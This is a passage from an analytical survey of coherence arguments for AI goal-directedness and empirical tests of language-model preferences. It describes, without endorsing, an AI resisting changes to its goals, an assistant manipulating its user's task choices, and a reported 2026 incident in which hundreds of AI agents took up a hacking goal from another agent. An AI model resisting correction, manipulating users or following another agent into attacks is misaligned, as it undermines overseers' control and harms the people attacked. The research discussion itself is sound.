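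Bales also suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, despite Thornley's rule for avoiding it. Thornley asks whether advanced AI will really decide by maximising expected utility, whereas Bales asks only how to model what it does. This seems right within a single decision tree, but an agent with preferential gaps may act like a different maximiser after a fresh start, which limits the model's usefulness for prediction.

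### Is immunity worth having?

Bales's case against avoidance begins with company boards. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences are cyclic even though each director's are transitive. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. Presumably the cycles do little harm, or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

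More intelligence might make a system less coherent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. An agent that notices more differences between situations can have more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

The benefits of immunity are smaller than they seem. A weakness does little harm if nobody exploits it, and a trader could exploit it only by knowing the system's preferences and having access to the right goods. If a cycle involves a rare mineral, for example, the trader needs some of the mineral. Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect a system from fraud, threats or people who understand the stock market better than it does.

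Making a system coherent enough to be immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. The effort could instead go into teaching it about finance. If the system represents the world in enough detail, maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable. Bales describes another drawback for an AI that designs its own successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it would pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse.

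These points count against complete immunity, but they are weaker against Yudkowsky, who was talking about violations that people can predict. Someone will probably remove a cycle that is easy to find and harmful to leave in place. Bales similarly allows that pressure against exploitation may push AI closer to expected utility maximisation, particularly in common situations and when dealing with people who might take advantage of it.

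Informativeness fails because any behaviour fits some utility function, so Bales thinks we need to restrict which functions a system could have. We might argue that the system will have a simple function, or one with a broad scope. For example, a system that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, at any time and in any place, would plausibly have reason to survive and gather resources. We also have to restrict the system's probabilities, because with suitable beliefs it could pursue chess victories by doing almost anything.

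These restrictions have to come from what we know about training, computation or how the system works. Our predictions then depend mostly on the restrictions and little on the axioms. Bales concludes that we should use expected utility theory alongside other models, including game theory and informal ideas about goals.

### Does coherence exert a force?

Grace had defended a more mentalist version of the argument in 2021, in reply to Shah. She pointed out that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. She also argued that coherence constrains the combination of an agent's behaviour and its internal preferences and beliefs. An observer can interpret Assistant-Bot's purchases as coherent by supposing that it likes agreeing to things. But if it really wants money and better memberships, it is giving away money for nothing and has a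 reason to change.

To show that such internal features are real, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We expect the couple who disagree to settle the matter eventually and drive off. A behaviourist could reply that the cars differ only in what will happen later, but we predicted that difference from a conflict inside one car, which we couldn't have learned by watching the cars stand still.

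Grace describes three ways in which coherence might exert a force:

- An agent may reform its own preferences.
- Designers or a selection process may favour more coherent agents.
- Coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to stay much as it was, but with less internal conflict. For example, a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less, because an agent with conflicting goals is like two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places, and so don't get far in either direction. Grace therefore thinks that coherence makes agents more goal-directed on average, and so at least slightly more dangerous.

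She doesn't claim to know how strong the force is, and notes that people remain stubbornly incoherent about Allais's lotteries. Her later page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), sets out conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, be able to change its own preferences, and want to become coherent because of the loss. The last condition can easily fail. An agent that has paid to go round a cycle might conclude that losing money is good, since it liked every exchange.

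Pressure from outside doesn't always favour coherence either. In another of Grace's examples, an assistant buys a red ball for $15 because it is Tuesday, although its owner wouldn't pay $13 for one on any day. The assistant's preferences may be coherent, but the owner has a reason to change them. Designers will push a system towards what they want, which makes it more coherent only where its incoherence harms their interests.

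### Shah's reply

Shah answered that Grace had mistaken his target, which was the claim that a superintelligent system must care about something because it is rational. He agreed that the argument works if we assume that a system cares about things, and that these are probably simple things, but then we have assumed from the start that it is goal-directed. He thought a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and found it questionable at best to say that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

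Grace then distinguished weakly having goals from strongly having them. Pressure toward coherence might turn an agent that twitches because of flickering, conflicting urges into one that systematically pursues some of them. Shah agreed, though neither knew how large the effect would be. They also agreed that this pressure probably doesn't apply to systems without any goals. Shah thought the weak point was the step from being intelligent to weakly having goals, which mathematics alone can't establish.

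The disagreement was smaller than it had seemed, because Shah didn't think his argument should greatly change anyone's estimate of whether people will build goal-directed AI. His argument shows only that the estimate can't be based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

There is now more direct evidence about weak goals. Levine argues that it is increasingly useful to describe and predict AI agents in terms of goals, citing a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another AI agent rather than a person. On the behavioural reading, this is good evidence that some systems have at least weak goals. A mentalist would also want to know what in the agents produced the behaviour. In either case, the evidence comes from what the agents did and didn't require a representation theorem.

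### Ngo and the health-points analogy

Ngo raised a more basic problem. He accepted Shah's point that a purely behavioural notion of expected utility maximisation applies to every agent. Grace's notion also refers to internal features, but Ngo objected that no one, including Grace, had satisfactorily explained what those features are. In a footnote, Grace had suggested that an aspect of a creature's inner workings might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo considered this another behavioural definition, which Shah's criticism would also undermine.

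He compared utility with the health points in computer games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about the points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so we might say they have something like health points too. But the theorems wouldn't tell us what a person's health points are, and talking about points instead of health would make us sound more precise than we are.

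A commenter replied that a theory of health points could still be a great advance. If it showed that similar injuries take away similar numbers of points, and that people usually die at zero, doctors could use it to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it wouldn't help them design an artificial liver. For that, they would need to know about cells, tissues and metabolic pathways, and aiming for the liver with the most health points would mislead them. He thought people who use utility functions to reason about how to design AI make the same mistake.

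Ngo was too quick to call Grace's footnote behavioural. Like Beck's functionalists, we can identify an inner state by its effects without reducing it to them. The calculator's stored utility for $40 is a clear example of the kind of inner feature Grace needs, since changing it changed many choices together. But we know where to find it because an engineer put it there. Ngo's challenge still applies to a system that learned its behaviour in training, since such a system may contain nothing that plays this role.

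### Coherence within a task

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept much of the criticism from Thornley and Bales, and conclude that engineers are free to build systems that, like tools, are coherent only within a particular task.

A system can have complete preferences across tasks even if its reward is adjusted to each task. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for a good summary and 4 for a good proof, and maximises its total over a year. Its preferences are complete because it can compare a year of summaries with a year of proofs, and it has an incentive to talk its user into asking for summaries.

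Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant instead have complete preferences only between histories with the same schedule of tasks, and preferential gaps between histories with different schedules. It would prefer a good proof to a bad one, but have no preference between a year of proofs and a year of summaries. They say that it would then have no reliable disposition to manipulate the schedule. The gaps may not ensure this, because an agent with no preference between two plans could follow either, including one that manipulates its user. The engineer would also have to make the assistant leave the schedule alone whenever it has no preference, which is a requirement on its behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such gaps into large systems.

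They also object that expected utility theory covers how an agent should satisfy its preferences, but not which preferences it ought to have. It doesn't explain why human lives matter, or when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency. This objection applies on both readings, because a system could obey every axiom and act on real inner attitudes while wanting something terrible.

### Recent restatements

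Levine's survey adds an argument about training to the one from competition. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's actions with a numerical reward, which gives the training process an explicit objective. But Levine warns that the trained system often doesn't adopt the reward as its own utility function, especially in an environment unlike the one in which it learned. He also considers the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

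The training argument is easier to apply than the competition argument, because we know what the developers rewarded. It supports predictions about how a system will choose in circumstances like those in training. It doesn't show which goals the system has, since systems with different inner goals could have earned the same rewards.

In one online debate, a defender of the theorem compared it with Newton's theory of gravity, arguing that it may not be the final theory but is the best available model of rational agents, so we shouldn't throw out its conclusions. A critic answered that Newton's theory is accurate in nearly every everyday setting and that we can prove when it isn't, but that we have no such rule for predicting when people or language models will maximise utility. Another critic added that intelligent people use evidence to revise what they want as well as what they believe.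 The critics are right that the comparison assumes a record of successful prediction, which for AI systems has to come from experiments.

### What each kind of result would license

If researchers tested a delivery robot on many combinations of parcels delivered and fuel used, and found that one utility function fit all its choices, they could use that function to predict its choices between new combinations under similar conditions. They couldn't use it to predict whether the robot would prevent its owner from changing its goals if it could, because the tests didn't include such a choice.

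If the researchers also found an inner state that ranks parcels against fuel and controls the robot's choices, they might predict that the robot would resist the change, provided it understood that the change would reduce its deliveries. They could also try to alter the ranking directly and check whether many choices changed together. With only a record of choices, they could retrain the robot until it chose differently, but they wouldn't know whether they had changed its goal or added exceptions, like the engineer's rule about gym discounts.

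| Purpose | What a result about choices would license | What a result about attitudes would license |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system | Predictions about similar choices in similar conditions | Predictions in unfamiliar conditions, if we also know what the system believes and that its attitudes control its actions |
| Judging it rational | A verdict on whether its choices are consistent, given outcomes that the observer has fixed | A verdict on whether its preferences conflict and whether it acts against them, but not on whether they are worth having |
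| Changing its goals | Retraining particular choices and testing them again, without knowing whether a goal has changed | Altering the state that produces the choices, and predicting which other choices will change and whether the system will resist |

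## Have language models been found to choose coherently?

Researchers test language models for coherence by offering a model many choices and checking whether a single ranking fits what it picks. The choices are usually just answers to questions. A model that says it would rather have $30 than $20 doesn't receive any money, so most of the evidence is about stated comparisons, and little is about trades or actions.

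The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes an early test in which Chen and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods, in problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 means full consistency, was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But the test used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and a model can pass such a test by following a very simple rule. If it spent half of every budget on each good, it would score exactly 1, because its choices would maximise the product of the two quantities.

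*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports choice experiments on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations came from the Chat and Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. This further training may therefore introduce violations.

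### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the much bolder claim that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

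The answers varied, so they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

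The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in more capable models. To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes and calculated how often a model's choices would form a cycle. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%, far below the 25% that coin tosses would give. The higher figures for smaller models are harder to interpret, because an agent with a clear ranking can also produce cycles if its choices are noisy. For example, if an agent picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time, sampling one choice from each pair gives a cycle about 5% of the time.

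Completeness is difficult to test when the only permitted answers are "A" and "B". Mazeika and colleagues instead measured how decisive the models were, and found that larger models were more decisive. When a model had no clear favourite, it often picked the same letter whichever outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and the utility model fits better when they average the answers from both orders, which turns such cases into an even split. But a preferential gap would produce the same pattern. Savage's small-bonus test could help distinguish such a gap from indifference.

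Their test of expected utility provides better evidence of a single scale. They compared the fitted utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average of the fitted utilities of its prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning. The lotteries are a partly separate test of the scale, because the scale also depends on how consistently a model picks one outcome over another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction has no such check, because it uses lotteries to define the utilities.

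### Probing and changing the utilities

A mentalist will want to know whether anything inside the models corresponds to these utilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes' estimates explained the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

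The probes show that the activations contain information about the ranking, but not that the model uses that information to choose. A probe might be detecting how favourably people usually write about an outcome, which could match the model's choices without causing them. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether many choices changed together, as they did when the engineer changed the calculator's stored utility for $40.

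Mazeika and colleagues' "utility control" method trains a model's answers, so it doesn't test this. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger Llama model played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. After training on 10,196 questions, the small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 new questions, up from 73.2%.

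The improvement on new questions suggests that the training changed something that many choices have in common, as a functionalist would expect of a preference. But the new questions came from the same pool of 373 outcomes, and the model did slightly worse on a separate test with open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The small model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards. (The largest models in the study did so over 60% of the time.) So the fitted utilities were a poor guide to how this model answered open questions, both before and after the training.

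### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They ask whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A, then it should also prefer A+ to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" for each, made up of seven versions that run from worst to best and differ in only one property. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. They had the model being tested choose between every version and each of the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, and calculated how often it picked the version. A ladder passes against a given outcome if this win rate never falls from one version to the next better one.

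Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these comparisons passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models could usually tell which version was better. When asked to choose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Here are the pass rates for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, meaning text that the model writes before it answers:

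| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most coherent, so coherence didn't rise steadily with size. Reasoning made five of the six models more coherent, and it helped the smallest one most.

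A model can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. Suppose it picks A over B 90% of the time and A+ over B 80% of the time. The ladder fails because the win rate has fallen, but the model usually prefers both versions to B, and the ranking A+, A, B fits its usual choices. A model can also pass by ignoring the improvements, because its win rate then doesn't fall. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rate hardly changed from the worst version to the best. With reasoning, it showed a statistically reliable upward trend in 58.0% of its comparisons. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed one in 86.1%, but had a much lower pass rate.

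GLM-4.5 Base, a model without assistant training, had the lowest score, 10.1%. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from the probabilities it gave to each answer rather than by counting answers, so tiny dips in probability probably lowered its score. They also found that models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and suggest this is because the training text contains real disagreement about these subjects. But only one ladder was about religion and three about personal freedom, which is too few to support much of an explanation.

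The ladders still helped to predict the models' choices. On choices held back from the fitting, a simple predictor that used ladder positions scored 91.8% on a standard measure of prediction, compared with 66.4% when the positions were shuffled. So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues measured how well one ranking fits overall, while Ajayi and colleagues counted any dip over seven steps as a failure. The models seem to have broad preferences that are less consistent in fine comparisons. The main disagreement is over whether larger models are more coherent, and the GPT-5.4 results are evidence against a simple trend.

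### Testing the four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with questions that also allowed "Indifferent" as an answer. Andrews describes the violations it found as widespread. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across several model families.

The four tests differ in how much they demand:

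- *Completeness.* They asked each question twice with the options swapped, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if it called the options incomparable or changed its choice with the order.
- *Transitivity.* They asked about all three pairs from a set of three options, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death. A cycle counted as a failure.
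- *Continuity.* They offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched only once.
- *Independence.* They checked whether adding the same third lottery to both options reversed the choice.

In the tests of continuity and independence, the model was instructed to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and can do the arithmetic will pass, so these two tests measure how well the model pursues a given goal more than whether its own preferences are coherent.

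The continuity test also can't detect a real violation. An agent that refused every gamble with any risk of getting $10 would break the axiom, but it would switch only once, at 100%, and pass. Andrews notes more generally that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. One of the published independence questions offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise. Anyone who prefers more money to less will take the first, including a person with Allais's preferences, so his four lotteries would have been a better test.

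*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similarly high scores from choices among portfolios. Most models scored almost perfectly on completeness, and continuity scores were at the maximum wherever the researchers could measure them. The weakest result was for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option to a menu not change how the others compare. That requirement is closer to Sen's conditions on menus than to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. All but one of the open models also favoured whichever option came first.

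### Conflicting preferences or noisy answers?

These studies need a rule for turning varying answers into a preference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a language model's choice is a probability distribution over two answers, and that variation in its answers doesn't by itself show irrationality. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. If we count whatever the model picks more than half the time as its preference, its preferences form a cycle. If we require 75%, the model has no preferences among the three options, so it violates completeness instead of transitivity.

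*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles may arise because a model switches between several coherent rankings. If a model follows the ranking of each of the three directors on Bales's company board a third of the time, its choices will form the same cycle as the board's majority votes. On the behavioural reading, the model has cyclic preferences. A mentalist could instead say that it has three coherent sets of preferences and no stable way of choosing between them.

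Asking a model the same question in several ways helps to separate random errors from conflicting judgements. *Latent Coherence* (2026) does this for probabilities. If a model puts the chance of rain at 30%, and the chance of a late train at 50% in rain and 10% otherwise, its overall chance of a late train should be 22%. A single answer of 30% might be a slip, but if the answer is too high however the question is worded, the model's judgements conflict. If the errors instead scatter around zero, the model is unstable.

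Rewording can also change preferences a great deal. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that models had strong and reproducible preferences in choices with no clear winner, but that seemingly unimportant changes to the question could alter them radically. A case study in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) changed the evaluation method and failed to replicate some of Mazeika and colleagues' high-level findings. Mazeika and colleagues had tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions, changing the syntax and the labels, and placing the questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout, so some changes matter much more than others.

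A model that traded on conflicting preferences might lose money. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed that models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive rankings can be exploited with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, and with money pumps. But a model that could see its earlier trades in the same conversation might refuse to complete the cycle of trades that a money pump requires.

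*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any next-word predictor must have intransitive preferences, so someone can always money-pump it. The low rate of cycles in large models doesn't refute this, because a single cycle makes preferences intransitive. But predicting words doesn't seem to guarantee intransitivity in every set of choices. If engineers trained a predictor until it reproduced all 13,263,825 choices of the calculator that maximised expected utility, its preferences over those lotteries would be transitive. The argument must therefore rely on choices outside such a set, or on the kind of text from which models learn.

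### Do models act on what they say?

A model's choice can contradict its written reasoning within a single response. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3, a small reasoning model, to choose between $20 and $30 or to say that it was indifferent. In its reasoning, it wrote that as an AI it couldn't receive money, considered what the user was testing, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then chose the $30. On the behavioural reading, it prefers the $30. A mentalist has to decide whether the model has any attitude to the money and, if so, whether the reasoning or the answer is better evidence of it.

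*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the probabilities language models state with the choices they make in medical diagnosis. The researchers asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and what they would decide. If the stated probability is the belief that guides the decision, then once we know it, nothing else about the case should help predict the decision. For example, if a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% chance of having the disease, but reliably treats one group and not the other, some other information must be affecting its choices. The test allows any utility function and some randomness, so caution or noise alone wouldn't make a model fail.

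The stated probabilities often failed this test, although the models still tended to act more often when they reported a higher risk. For the strongest models, the failures were small. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from decisions presented in several ways. A model's actions varied systematically, as if they depended on a single underlying degree of belief, but they didn't always match the result of applying the prompt's decision rule to its stated probability. If the rule is to act above 50%, a model might reliably act on cases it rates at 40%. Its stated probabilities would then be a useful guide to its belief, but not an exact report of it.

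This makes it harder to infer a model's preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers utilities from models' actions together with their stated probabilities, because the same action can fit different utilities if the beliefs differ, as with the farmer and the drought. Varying how the models were asked for their probabilities didn't significantly change the results. That makes it less likely that the wording distorted the inferred utilities, but it doesn't show that the models acted on the probabilities they stated.

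There is less evidence on whether stated values predict conduct. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* ranks models' values using 43,960 chat questions, each of which lets a model express either of two values. The rankings only sometimes predicted how the models behaved in other settings unrelated to safety. Nair and Wang, in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, point out that most tests of values use short answers, while people mostly use models for longer, open-ended ones. Choosing between two sentences about poverty is even less like acting as an agent with a budget and a set of tools.

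### Tests that need no answer key

Andrews proposes a more systematic approach. Because a representation theorem works in both directions, a tester can use its axioms to check a model's answers against one another without knowing the right answers. The tester generates choice problems, collects the model's responses, and calculates a penalty that is zero only if the responses are coherent. Developers could report the penalty as a score or train the model to reduce it. Andrews suggests three versions:

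- *Probabilities.* De Finetti's theorem says that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book is possible. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. At those prices it would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it doesn't. It pays 55 cents and always gets back 50. The penalty is this sure loss per dollar of tickets, or 0.05.
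- *Budgets.* The penalty is 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index. The index can equal 1 even when choices conflict, if the rejected bundle cost exactly what the model spent. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this.
- *Beliefs and utilities together.* A theorem by Echenique and Saito (2015) identifies when purchases of bets fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function on which extra money never becomes more valuable.

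The third test can detect conflicts that the second misses. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 in a drought. With $3 to spend and both kinds priced at 30 cents, it buys five of each. Then the price of rain tickets rises to 60 cents, its budget rises to $5.40, and it buys seven rain tickets and four drought tickets. The two purchases pass Afriat's test because the second would have cost more than $3 at the original prices. But a model that chose five of each at equal prices has no reason to hold more rain tickets than drought tickets once rain tickets cost twice as much. Andrews's penalty for this pair of purchases is 0.2. He found no study that had run such a test on a language model.

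Even this test assumes that money has the same utility in every state, so the farmer who needs it more in a drought could fail it without being confused. Andrews mentions a version of the theorem that allows for this, and others that allow people to avoid bets with unknown odds.

Andrews wants the penalty to rise if a model chooses differently when a tester rewords the same formal problem. This rule fixes the outcomes in advance, much as an economist does by specifying the goods. It is sensible for a budget problem, where only the prices and quantities are meant to matter, but less clearly so for moral questions, where two descriptions can draw attention to different considerations.

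### A model, a persona or a prompt?

Andrews advises testers to give the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions, because it isn't clear that judgements made in different roles should agree. Testers therefore have to decide which agent they are testing.

Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was one American politician or another, and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. If we pooled the answers, the model would look badly incoherent, even though each politician's answers might be quite consistent.

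Smaller instructions have large effects too. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to act as someone feeling mild fear, it never chose to gamble. When they instead added a "fear" signal to its internal activations, it became more cautious but still responded to the size of the expected gain. Both methods slightly reduced how often it satisfied the axioms. Andrews also reports that Wen (2025) found models' budget choices became substantially less consistent when the models were given roles such as "economist".

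Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, argue that studies of model-level values have checked only incidental changes to the prompt, such as syntax and the order of options. They ask whether the measured values stay the same when people deploy the model in a different context. A result from a bare question with two options describes the model's default character in that setting, and may be a poor guide to the same model's values when it works as a tutor or a coding agent. Sometimes the model may not even have a stable default. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* reports that with standard prompts, the values a model expressed within one session didn't fit together the way people's values do.

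On the behavioural reading, we can assign dispositions to the model together with a prompt, and check each such combination for coherence. We can also treat the whole model as one agent whose outcomes include the role it is playing, so choosing differently as Sanders and as Trump isn't a conflict. We can't determine from the choices which description to use. The first is more useful for a company that deploys a model with a fixed prompt, because the company needs to know what that combination will do.

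A mentalist can ask what produces the answers. The model may have preferences of its own and imitate other people's when told to. Or it may have only a general ability to work out what a given character would choose, with the helpful assistant as one more character. Either would produce coherent answers in each role. The probes don't distinguish the two explanations, because a ranking worked out for a character would also leave traces in the model's activations.

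### What would a perfect score show?

If a model in one fixed role passed all three of Andrews's tests on a large and varied set of problems, that would be good evidence, on the behavioural reading, that the model in that role is rational in the tested choices. Andrews points out that no further test of the same data could then reject its rationality by that standard. Its choices on new problems could still fail the tests, and the result would depend on which goods, payments and events the tester listed. Andrews also stresses that the model's probabilities and utilities could both be terrible.

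For a mentalist, a perfect score would be weaker evidence if the developers had trained the model on the penalty. Without that training, thousands of consistent answers would be surprising unless something inside the model, such as a stable set of valuations, contributed to all of them. If the developers had penalised every conflict they found, we would expect consistent answers whether or not the model had such valuations. They could preserve some of the evidence by excluding whole kinds of problem from training and testing the model on those.

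Passing in one role also doesn't show whether the preferences belong to the model or to the role. A capable model might score perfectly both as a miser and as a philanthropist, because it can work out what each would choose. It would then be very good at keeping preferences consistent, but to attribute any of them to the model itself, a mentalist would need to find preferences that keep affecting its choices in roles that give it no reason to have them.

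## Can an AI system's goals or beliefs be inferred from its behaviour?

A system's behaviour depends on its goals, its beliefs, and how well it plans. A robot that delivers few parcels might not aim to deliver more, or it might have that aim but be bad at finding addresses. To infer its goal from its deliveries, we have to assume something about its skill.

### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

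*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine looks for a reward function that would explain the actions it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann had human behaviour in mind, but their proofs apply to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the whole policy has to work out which R and p produced it.

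Suppose a delivery robot can take any of three routes, on which it would deliver 9, 6 and 2 parcels, and it always takes the first. At least four pairs fit:

| Rewards for the three routes | Planner |
|---|---|
| 9, 6, 2 | Take the route with the highest reward |
| −9, −6, −2 | Take the route with the lowest reward |
| 0, 0, 0 | Take the first route, whatever the rewards |
| 1, 0, 0 | Take the route with the highest reward |

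In the first row, the robot wants to deliver parcels and does it well. In the second, it wants to avoid delivering them but does the exact opposite. In the third, it wants nothing, and in the fourth, it wants to drive the first route for its own sake, like Shah's twitching robot. Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows that policy.

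Watching the robot in more environments wouldn't solve the problem. If we knew that it always planned perfectly, its choices in enough environments would determine its reward function up to a change of scale. But without that assumption, a planner that ignores the reward could also produce the robot's choices in every environment, and such a planner is compatible with any reward function.

Someone who wants to help the robot needs to know which row is correct, because they should deliver more parcels if it is the first and fewer if it is the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever a helper does without knowing the goal, there is some possible goal for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. A helper with two options can achieve this limit by tossing a coin.

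### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right split

Preferring simpler pairs does little to rule out the alternatives in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows can be described by adding a short instruction to a program for the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. Reversing the signs also takes only a short instruction, so the pair in the second row is never much more complex than the one in the first.

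This also applies to the calculator described earlier, whose three stored utilities explain 13,263,825 choices. The utilities give us a short description of its policy, but we can put that whole description into the planner and set the reward to zero. The resulting program is hardly any longer, and it describes the calculator as having no goal. Fernandez's appeal to simplicity can therefore help us find a program that predicts a system well, but we can't use it to identify which part of that program is the goal.

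The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair we would accept for a human being is much more complex than the trivial ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay, and why this seems to happen more with chocolate than with wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices between Allais's lotteries were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The complexity argument is weaker for an AI system if engineers wrote its planner themselves, as they do with the search procedure in a chess program.

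Humans often agree about what other people want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we didn't learn from observation. One plausible assumption is that agents are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which excludes the second row. A behaviourist might think no assumption is needed, because all four rows describe the same dispositions and therefore the same preferences. This view is consistent, but it implies that the robot can't be wrong about how to get what it wants.

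### Recovering beliefs from good performance

Researchers have had more success inferring beliefs, because they assume they know the goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision with a known utility function. The agent knows how its environment has changed since training and must choose well without further practice.

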